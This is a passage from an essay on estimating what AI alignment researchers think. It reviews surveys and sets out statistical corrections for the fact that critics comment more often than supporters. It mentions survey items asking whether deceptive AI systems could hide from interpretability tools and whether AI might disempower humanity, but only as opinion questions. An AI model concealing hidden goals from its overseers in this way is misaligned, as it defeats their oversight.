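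The directions in AE Studio's ranking were also broad. Respondents could know that interpretability was popular and still misjudge what colleagues thought of sparse autoencoders, or of a particular plan for using them. Many of the critical threads on forums come from disputes at that level, which the ranking did not test. The NLP survey came closer with its statements about explainable models and black-box interpretability. Researchers' guesses about those statements were off by 14 and 7 points, but they underestimated the share of critics rather than overestimating it.

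### Competing explanations for the errors about colleagues

Selective response could explain two of the alignment researchers' mistakes. Someone who thinks a project will speed up AI development has a reason to object under the post announcing it, while someone who sees no conflict has nothing to add. Similarly, a post that claims progress gives pessimists something to dispute. Readers would then overestimate how many colleagues see a conflict and how many have lost hope.

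This explanation works less well for timelines. Expecting AGI soon doesn't in itself mean disagreeing with anyone, and a forecast can draw objections both from people who find it too early and from people who find it too late. The prominence of certain authors is a more natural explanation. According to the review, a group's most visible members are often those who hold its distinctive beliefs most strongly. Alignment researchers differ from most other AI researchers in their concern that powerful AI will arrive soon and be hard to control. If the best-known authors are the most worried, researchers will think their colleagues have shorter timelines, less hope and more fear of capabilities research than they actually do, which would explain all three errors.

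Two other surveys fit this explanation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. The interviewer had expected more of them to share standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, and concluded that outsiders may not realise how divided the field is. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that they worry less about extinction than the prominent researchers whose warnings make headlines. Neither survey shows that famous authors caused anyone's mistakes, but in both, the familiar public position was less widespread than it seemed.

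People may also infer a community's opinion from what its funders pay for. When AE Studio surveyed the alignment researchers, it also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. The effective altruists rated the promise of AI risk as a cause at 3.84 out of 5, but predicted that their community would rate it 4.43. The company observed that the most heavily funded causes matched the predicted ratings more closely than the actual ones, and suggested that effective altruists were attributing the priorities of major funders such as Open Philanthropy to everyone else.

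A researcher who works on a larger survey of effective altruists disputed that result. In the larger survey, people who were more involved prioritised AI risk more strongly, and it was among the top causes for more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations. If that survey was closer to the truth, AE Studio's respondents guessed the community's views correctly but were not a representative sample of it. AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, while the other survey asked how much priority each should get. Both points may be right, which makes it hard to prove that the community misjudges itself.

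Another problem is that AE Studio's prediction questions used an agreement scale. If 40% of researchers expected AGI within five years and everybody knew it, their own answers would range from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but their predictions about the community as a whole should be roughly the same, probably "somewhat disagree". A chart of the answers would look quite different from a chart of the predictions, even though nobody had made a mistake. The NLP survey avoided this by asking for a percentage.

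However, wording probably doesn't explain all of the error about timelines, because most respondents leaned one way and expected the community to lean the other. Later evidence also supports their own answers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The median was 2033, and only 22% gave 2030 or earlier. The definition of AGI included the ability to do most physical jobs, which pushed some of the dates back. But the organisers had invited people especially concerned about AI, and most still expected AGI to take more than five years.

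Neither the NLP survey nor AE Studio's experimentally compared people who read comments with people who didn't, so neither can show that comments caused a particular mistake. Donati and Song's experiment suggests that comments can contribute to such errors, but the influence of prominent authors seems to explain the pattern among alignment researchers better.

### Who answers surveys of researchers

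AE Studio recruited almost all of its alignment respondents through LessWrong. The survey therefore probably missed many of the people Wei Dai met at the 2019 retreat, who worked on alignment but seldom or never posted on LessWrong. Unlike a comment thread, the survey could include readers who never comment, but researchers who avoid the site had little chance to take part. The results mostly show how well the forum's readers know each other's views.

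AE Studio gave $40 to a charity of each eligible respondent's choice. Of the 93 donations, 37 went to the AI Safety Camp, which trains people who want to enter the field and was short of money at the time. One person filled in the survey after seeing a message on the camp's Slack channel. They wanted their donation to go to the camp but were not sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Another person started the survey but abandoned it, and suspected that those who finished were mostly junior.

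AE Studio had a reasonable answer to this. About 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation. Only seven said they were involved with the camp. Respondents included at least one person from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. But we can't infer much about a company's staff from one employee, and some answers varied with experience. According to a reader who explored the published data, about 55% of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported a pause or dramatic slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

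Direct invitations can reach people who would never see a forum post, though many don't reply. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions on existential risk from AI to about 117 people at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. He got 44 replies (38%), none from people who named DeepMind as their employer. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they answered.

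A few people can noticeably change the result of a survey this small. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI put this at 80% on average, compared with 28% for people who named another employer. Leaving those five out would lower the overall average from about 40% to 35%. In another 2021 survey, 75 respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 23% on average. Only one person in that survey identified as working at MIRI. It also offered fourteen answer choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low estimates seem more normal.

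Before the results came in, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the survey's other question. Among the 19 respondents he could match to that description, 58% did. Bensinger took this as some evidence against his prediction, but so many replies were missing that it is hard to say how far off it was.

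Surveying many more people does not necessarily bring in more alignment researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 replies (10%). Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

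Field also found that 58% of respondents had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the name. A survey of AI experts in general is therefore a poor way to learn what informed people think of an alignment agenda, even if everybody replies. Survey results also depend on where respondents work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those in academia were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than those at the leading companies.

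The odds formula implies that even a survey with a 5% response rate gives the right balance on average if people on both sides of a question are equally likely to respond. A survey that covers many subjects and offers a donation for each response gives people reasons to answer other than annoyance at one agenda. This probably makes k closer to 1 than in a thread, though none of these surveys measured it.

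### CaML's polls of a community and a panel

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared the views of EA Forum users with those of a panel of 14 researchers. The study came from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. The researchers first rated 14 statements privately, and CaML then posted those statements and one more as public polls on the forum. The scale ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The public polls received 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement, and just over 100 comments.

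The two groups differed most over s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Forum users tended to disagree that extra work on s-risks was more important than extra work on existential risks (an average of −1.2), while the panel tended to agree (+1.2). Both groups doubted that research on s-risks was on track. Most forum users (84%) thought that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide from interpretability tools, but the panel was close to evenly split (+0.4). Some panel members said that it depended on details, such as whether developers trained models in a way that pressured them to hide.

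One EA Forum user objected that the panel did not represent alignment researchers. By that user's count, about five of the fourteen worked primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. The user did not believe that nearly half of core alignment researchers work on those subjects. CaML agreed that its caveat about this, which was at the end of its report, belonged at the top.

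The objection removes most of the value of the s-risk comparison, since a panel with several people who work on suffering would probably rate s-risk work highly. It matters less for interpretability, because concern for animals has no obvious connection to how someone would rate it. But fourteen people are too few to support firm conclusions. Even if they had been a random sample, their average on interpretability could easily have been anywhere from about −1.1 to +1.9. The poll gives a reason to doubt that researchers are as pessimistic about interpretability as EA Forum users, but it doesn't show that they are optimistic.

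The forum voters were also a self-selected group. CaML advertised the polls on LessWrong and in a newsletter by Scott Alexander, a blogger who was on the panel, but people could vote only on the EA Forum. CaML asked for people's own opinions, not their guesses about other people's, so the polls can't show whether either group misjudged the other. CaML did say that many people it had spoken to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood, so at least some of them must have been wrong.

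Several disagreements were partly about what words meant. People who agreed that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering tended to compare the attention this suffering gets with how much of it there is, while those who disagreed tended to compare that attention with how much most people care. One reader declined to vote because their answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer considerably after realizing from a comment that they had misunderstood the question. The votes and comments were on the same page, so the comments could influence the votes as well as help explain them.

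## Estimating community views from public feedback

An author with a critical comment thread and no survey can try to estimate readers' views from the comments. In the running example, 1,000 people read a post that defends a research agenda, and twelve critics and seven supporters comment. The author sees those 19 people and perhaps a view count, but cannot see that 300 of the readers disagree.

### Dividing by k

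Unequal comment rates multiply the odds of disagreement by the response ratio, k, so dividing by k reverses the distortion:

**odds among readers = odds among commenters / k**

The odds among commenters are 12/7, or 1.71. Dividing any odds by one plus the odds turns them into a share. The result depends heavily on k:

| Assumed k | Odds among readers | Readers who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 77% |
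| 1 | 1.71 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 18% |

The thread fits every row equally well, so the author has to get k from somewhere else.

A rough estimate of k, how many times as likely critics are to comment as supporters, is sometimes enough to tell which side has the majority. Readers would be evenly split if k equaled the number of critics divided by the number of supporters, which is 1.7 here. If k is higher, most readers agree with the post. The student experiments on selective response implied a k of about 1.6, and the climate forum implied one between 2 and 3.5, so we can't tell from this thread which side has the majority. Forty critics and four supporters would be much better evidence, because most readers would then disagree with the post unless critics were more than ten times as likely to comment.

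Chance adds to the uncertainty. With 19 commenters, the 95% interval for the critical share runs from about 41% to 81%. Even if the author knew that k was exactly 4, the share of readers who disagree could be from 15% to 51%.

A forum could measure k by surveying a random sample of one post's readers and comparing their answers with the thread. If 15 out of 50 disagreed, the estimate of k would be 4. But the margin of error for that sample is about 13 points, so the true value of k could be from about 2.3 to 8. Pooling several posts would narrow the range, though k probably differs between posts that support the forum's majority view and posts that challenge it.

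### Assuming nothing about the silent readers

The most cautious estimate does not use k. Twelve readers are known to disagree and seven are known to agree, while the other 981 were silent. The share of readers who disagree could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if all the silent readers agree, to 99.3%, if they all disagree.

Statisticians call a quantity "partially identified" when the data are compatible with more than one value. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but gave them up because they were often too wide. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to other problems, and it becomes more powerful when combined with modest assumptions.

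One such assumption is that readers who disagree are at least as likely to comment as readers who agree. That alone lowers the upper bound from 99.3% to 63%. Assuming that readers who disagree are at most eight times as likely to comment raises the lower bound from 1.2% to 18%. Anyone who doubts the estimate can see which assumption produced each bound.

Another option is to assume what share of silent readers disagree. If between 10% and 50% of them do, then between 11% and 50% of all readers disagree. The two ranges are almost identical because 98% of readers are silent.

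Pollsters often try to correct for missing data by weighting (counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily) or imputation (filling in missing answers with estimates). *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) calls such methods useless when nothing is known about the preferences of people who didn't respond. On a forum, someone might weight the commenters so that professionals and hobbyists count in proportion to their share of the community. This would work only if, within each group, the people who comment have the same opinions as those who don't. There is reason to doubt this when people's opinions affect whether they comment.

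### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the error of any incomplete sample into three parts:

**error = correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation**

The error is the sample's average minus the population's average, and f is the share of the population that responded. The standard deviation measures how much views differ across the population. For a yes-or-no question, it is largest when people are evenly split. The correlation measures how a person's view is related to whether they respond. It is zero if critics and supporters are equally likely to respond, and positive if critics are more likely to.

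The identity is exact because it only rearranges the definition of the error, and it holds whatever people's reasons for responding. But it requires answers to be recorded correctly. If a coder counts a supporter's minor objection as disagreement, for example, this adds an error that the identity leaves out.

In the running example:

- f is 0.019 (19 out of 1,000), so the middle term is √(0.981/0.019), or 7.2.
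- 30% of readers disagree, so the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46.
- The correlation between disagreeing and commenting, across all 1,000 readers, is 0.10.

Multiplying the three gives 0.33, which is the 33-point gap between the 63% of commenters who disagree and the 30% of readers who do.

The correlation is only 0.10 because 288 of the 300 readers who disagree stay silent too, so knowing that someone disagrees does little to predict whether they will comment. Even if all 19 commenters were critics, the correlation would be only 0.21. But because so few readers respond, the middle term multiplies the correlation by seven.

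Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would typically be about as far off. For this thread, that number is two, so the author could have learned about as much by asking two randomly chosen readers. By contrast, if 115 readers voted and split 70 to 45, as in the earlier example of agreement votes, the tally would be worth about 25 randomly chosen readers.

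With 100,000 readers and the same comment rates, f and the correlation would not change, so the 1,900 commenters would still give an estimate only about as accurate as one from two random readers.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. But if 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) had responded with that correlation, their answers would have been about as accurate as those of 400 randomly chosen voters. The usual margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, so with 2.3 million responses an analyst would have been very confident in the wrong number. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

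The identity alone can't correct an estimate based on a thread, because everyone in the thread commented, so it contains no direct information about how opinion affects commenting. Meng suggests estimating the correlation from cases where the truth later becomes known, such as past elections, and using it as a starting point for similar cases. Research agendas have no equivalent of an election result, so a forum would need to survey a random sample of its readers instead.

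### Using silence as data on eBay

Dellarocas and Wood corrected for unequal response rates without surveying anyone. About 99% of the buyers' ratings in their eBay data were positive, but they estimated with their most detailed model that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied.

They could do this because buyers and sellers rated each other. Suppose only buyers could leave ratings, and each buyer was either satisfied or dissatisfied. The data would be the shares of buyers who posted praise, posted a complaint or stayed silent. These shares add up to 100%, so only two are independent. But there would be three unknowns: the share of buyers who were satisfied, how often satisfied buyers post, and how often dissatisfied buyers post. Many combinations of these would fit the same data.

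When sellers can rate too, each auction falls into one of nine patterns, such as "buyer positive, seller silent". The shares of auctions in these patterns provide eight independent numbers, while the unknowns increase only to seven: three for how often each combination of buyer and seller experiences occurs, and four posting rates. The equations now have a single solution.

By the counts in Dellarocas and Wood's paper, buyers stayed silent in 26% of the auctions where the seller left positive feedback, but in about 70% of those where the seller left negative feedback. Silence was therefore more common when something had gone wrong, and the model uses differences like this to estimate what silent traders experienced. The model also needs the number of auctions in which neither side left feedback (6,026 in this sample). eBay did not publish such figures for individual traders, and Dellarocas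 and Wood argued that it should.

Two-sided ratings are not enough without further assumptions. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that each level of satisfaction matched one type of rating, and that traders either rated honestly or said nothing. They proved that without such restrictions, the data would again fit many different answers.

A forum thread presents the same problem as the one-sided version of eBay. The author knows that 1.2% of readers posted criticism and 0.7% posted support, but has three unknowns: the share of readers who disagree, the comment rate among those who disagree, and the comment rate among those who agree. Authors don't rate their readers, and usually don't know who they are, so there is no second set of ratings to help with the estimate.

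Feedback on eBay was also biased towards praise, so an author needs to know the direction of the bias before trying to correct it. An analyst who assumed that unhappy buyers were four times as likely to post as happy ones would have lowered the estimated share of dissatisfied buyers from 1% to about 0.25%, while the model's estimate was 21%.

Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* describes a simpler way to account for buyers who leave no rating. Chris Nosko and Steve Tadelis, who had access to eBay's internal data, divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions instead of only the rated ones. For example, two sellers with 99 positive ratings and one negative rating would both score 99% on eBay's measure. If one had completed 120 transactions and the other 150, their new scores would be 82.5% and 66%. In an experiment, the researchers made sellers with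 better scores more prominent in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return to eBay.

Dividing the number of supportive comments by the number of readers would not work as a way to measure support on a forum, because nearly everyone who reads a LessWrong post says nothing, including people who like it. On eBay, many buyers left praise as a courtesy, so a lack of praise could suggest a problem. Even there, silence might become less informative if buyers knew that it counted against the seller. One of the blog's readers suggested that fewer buyers would then stay silent.

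### Asking people who did not comment

The information missing from a thread is mostly about people who said nothing, so the best remedies involve asking them. They differ in cost and in the bias they leave:

| Remedy | Cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of a random sample | A list of people, a short message and reminders | Some people do not reply |
| Anonymous poll | A few minutes to set up | People choose whether to vote |
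| Prediction question | One extra survey question | The survey's own bias, plus guesses based on comment threads |
| Commissioned reviews | Weeks of work, and often fees | There are few reviewers, and the commissioner picks them |
| Stating agreements before objections | Extra writing for each commenter | People with no objections still say nothing |

A random sample usually gives the most accurate estimate for the effort. If 30% of readers disagree, 50 replies will typically give an estimate within 13 points of the true figure, and 200 replies within about six. These margins assume that everyone in the sample replies. If an author writes to 100 people, and 15 of the 50 who reply disagree, the true share among the 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. If reminders raise the number of replies to 80, and 24 disagree, the range shrinks to between 24% and 44%. An author with limited time is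 therefore better off sending reminders to the same 100 people than inviting another 1,000.

The main obstacle to sampling a post's readers is getting a list of them. The people who run a forum can presumably see which logged-in users opened a post, but its author can't. The author could instead sample from the target population, for example everyone who has co-written an alignment paper in the past two years. This would also avoid the bias that arises when readers differ from researchers. Many of these researchers will not have read the post, so the question has to make sense without it.

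An anonymous poll takes readers one click, and critics have less reason to fear answering. It is still voluntary, so it has its own k. The author can run the poll before opening the comments so that they don't influence the votes. A private poll of a small group can be more accurate, because nearly everyone may answer. If 18 of the 20 people at a workshop respond, the no-assumption bounds are ten points apart, though they apply only to that workshop.

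Commissioned reviews can bring out lukewarm opinions that nobody would post, as Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's work did. A handful of reviewers is more useful for learning people's reasons than for estimating how many people hold a view.

### Prediction questions and the "surprisingly popular" answer

If a survey includes prediction questions, publishing respondents' guesses about each other next to their actual answers lets people correct a mistaken perceived consensus.

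Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use people's guesses about how others will answer to find out which answer is right. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, so the surprisingly popular answer was "no", which is correct.

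Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge.

The method seems well suited to a field where an informed minority may be right, but it estimates what is true, not what people think. Someone who wants to know how many researchers support an agenda needs only those researchers' own answers.

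Disagreement bias could also distort researchers' predictions of their peers' views. Suppose that 30% of researchers reject an agenda, but critical threads lead them to expect that 47% do. Actual support is then 70%, higher than the predicted 53%, which makes support the surprisingly popular answer. The method would endorse the agenda just because people had read unrepresentative comments, even if its supporters had no special knowledge.

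Prelec and colleagues point out that the method can't go beyond the evidence respondents have, and suggest stating this limit in the question. A survey might ask whether, given current evidence, interpretability tools are more likely than not to detect hidden goals. They also warn that, on controversial topics, respondents can manipulate the result by falsely predicting that few people will choose the answer they favour. A scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum discourages this by rewarding accurate predictions and honest answers.

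Whether an agenda will make AI safer is partly a question about the future, and the "surprisingly popular" method has less of a track record on such questions. Researchers had previously applied it mainly to facts, so Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested it on football and basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

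Comparing dozens of agendas would also take each respondent a long time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) adapts the method so that each person ranks only a few options and predicts how others will rank them. An algorithm then combines the partial rankings into a full one.

### Stating agreements before objections

Commenters can make threads more informative by saying what they agree with before they object. Paul Christiano (2022) did this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's pessimistic post about AI risk. Christiano listed 19 points of agreement, then 27 of disagreement.

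Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on substantial points, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. Some of the disagreements also included concessions. For example, Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, but agreed that the problem seemed hard and that many people were too optimistic about it. Christiano later explained that he listed the agreements partly because a reader who saw only the 27 objections might have concluded that he thought everything was fine.

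The numbered points also made it easy for others to agree in public. One researcher replied that they agreed with almost all of the post and listed the exceptions by number. The post also prompted another person to say that they had privately written their own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, much of which matched Christiano's. They had not published it because that would have taken a lot of work, they were not well known, and they expected someone more established to write a better reply.

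A reviewer of the post on LessWrong later wrote that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. The reviewer thought the post and the responses to it had made beliefs in AI safety more transparent, and that stating one's beliefs could be useful even without much justification. This is one person's impression, and the people who responded to the post were self-selected, like any other commenters.

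Listing agreements mainly solves the problem of partial disagreement. If the ten readers in the earlier example, who each rejected a different claim, had begun by saying that they accepted the other nine, anyone could have seen that nine of the ten supported each claim. But the practice doesn't remove selective response, because a reader who accepts all ten claims still has little reason to write.

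### A procedure for authors

An author facing the twelve critics and seven supporters could take these steps:

1. Write down each distinct objection once, without recording who made it or how many people repeated it. Decide whether it is correct and, if so, whether it undermines the main claim. Doing this before counting anything keeps the number of critics from influencing the judgement.
2. Correct the post or answer the objections. If one of them is fatal, the agenda has a serious problem even if 70% of readers like it.
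3. Work out whether any decision depends on what other people think. Whether an interpretability method works does not, but the chance of finding collaborators might. If no decision depends on it, there is no need to estimate opinion.
4. Define the target population, and remember that readers of the post may differ from it.
5. Count people instead of comments, leaving out the author. Sort them by their view of the main claim, and ask those whose view is unclear whether they think the agenda is worth pursuing overall.
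6. Divide the number of critics by the number of supporters to find the k at which readers would be evenly split. Then choose a plausible range for k and give a reason for it. For a disputed agenda, 1.5 to 4 would be reasonable given the evidence from other forums. The range should extend below 1 if critics have reason to keep quiet, for example because the author controls their funding.
7. Report the count and the assumption together. Here, the author could write that twelve of 19 commenters disagreed, and that if k is between 1.5 and 4, this implies that 30% to 53% of readers disagree, before allowing for chance. If there is no basis for choosing a range for k, the author should give only the count of commenters.
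8. If the two ends of the range would lead to different decisions, survey a random sample of the target population. If that is impossible, treat the level of support as unknown and decide on the strength of the arguments.
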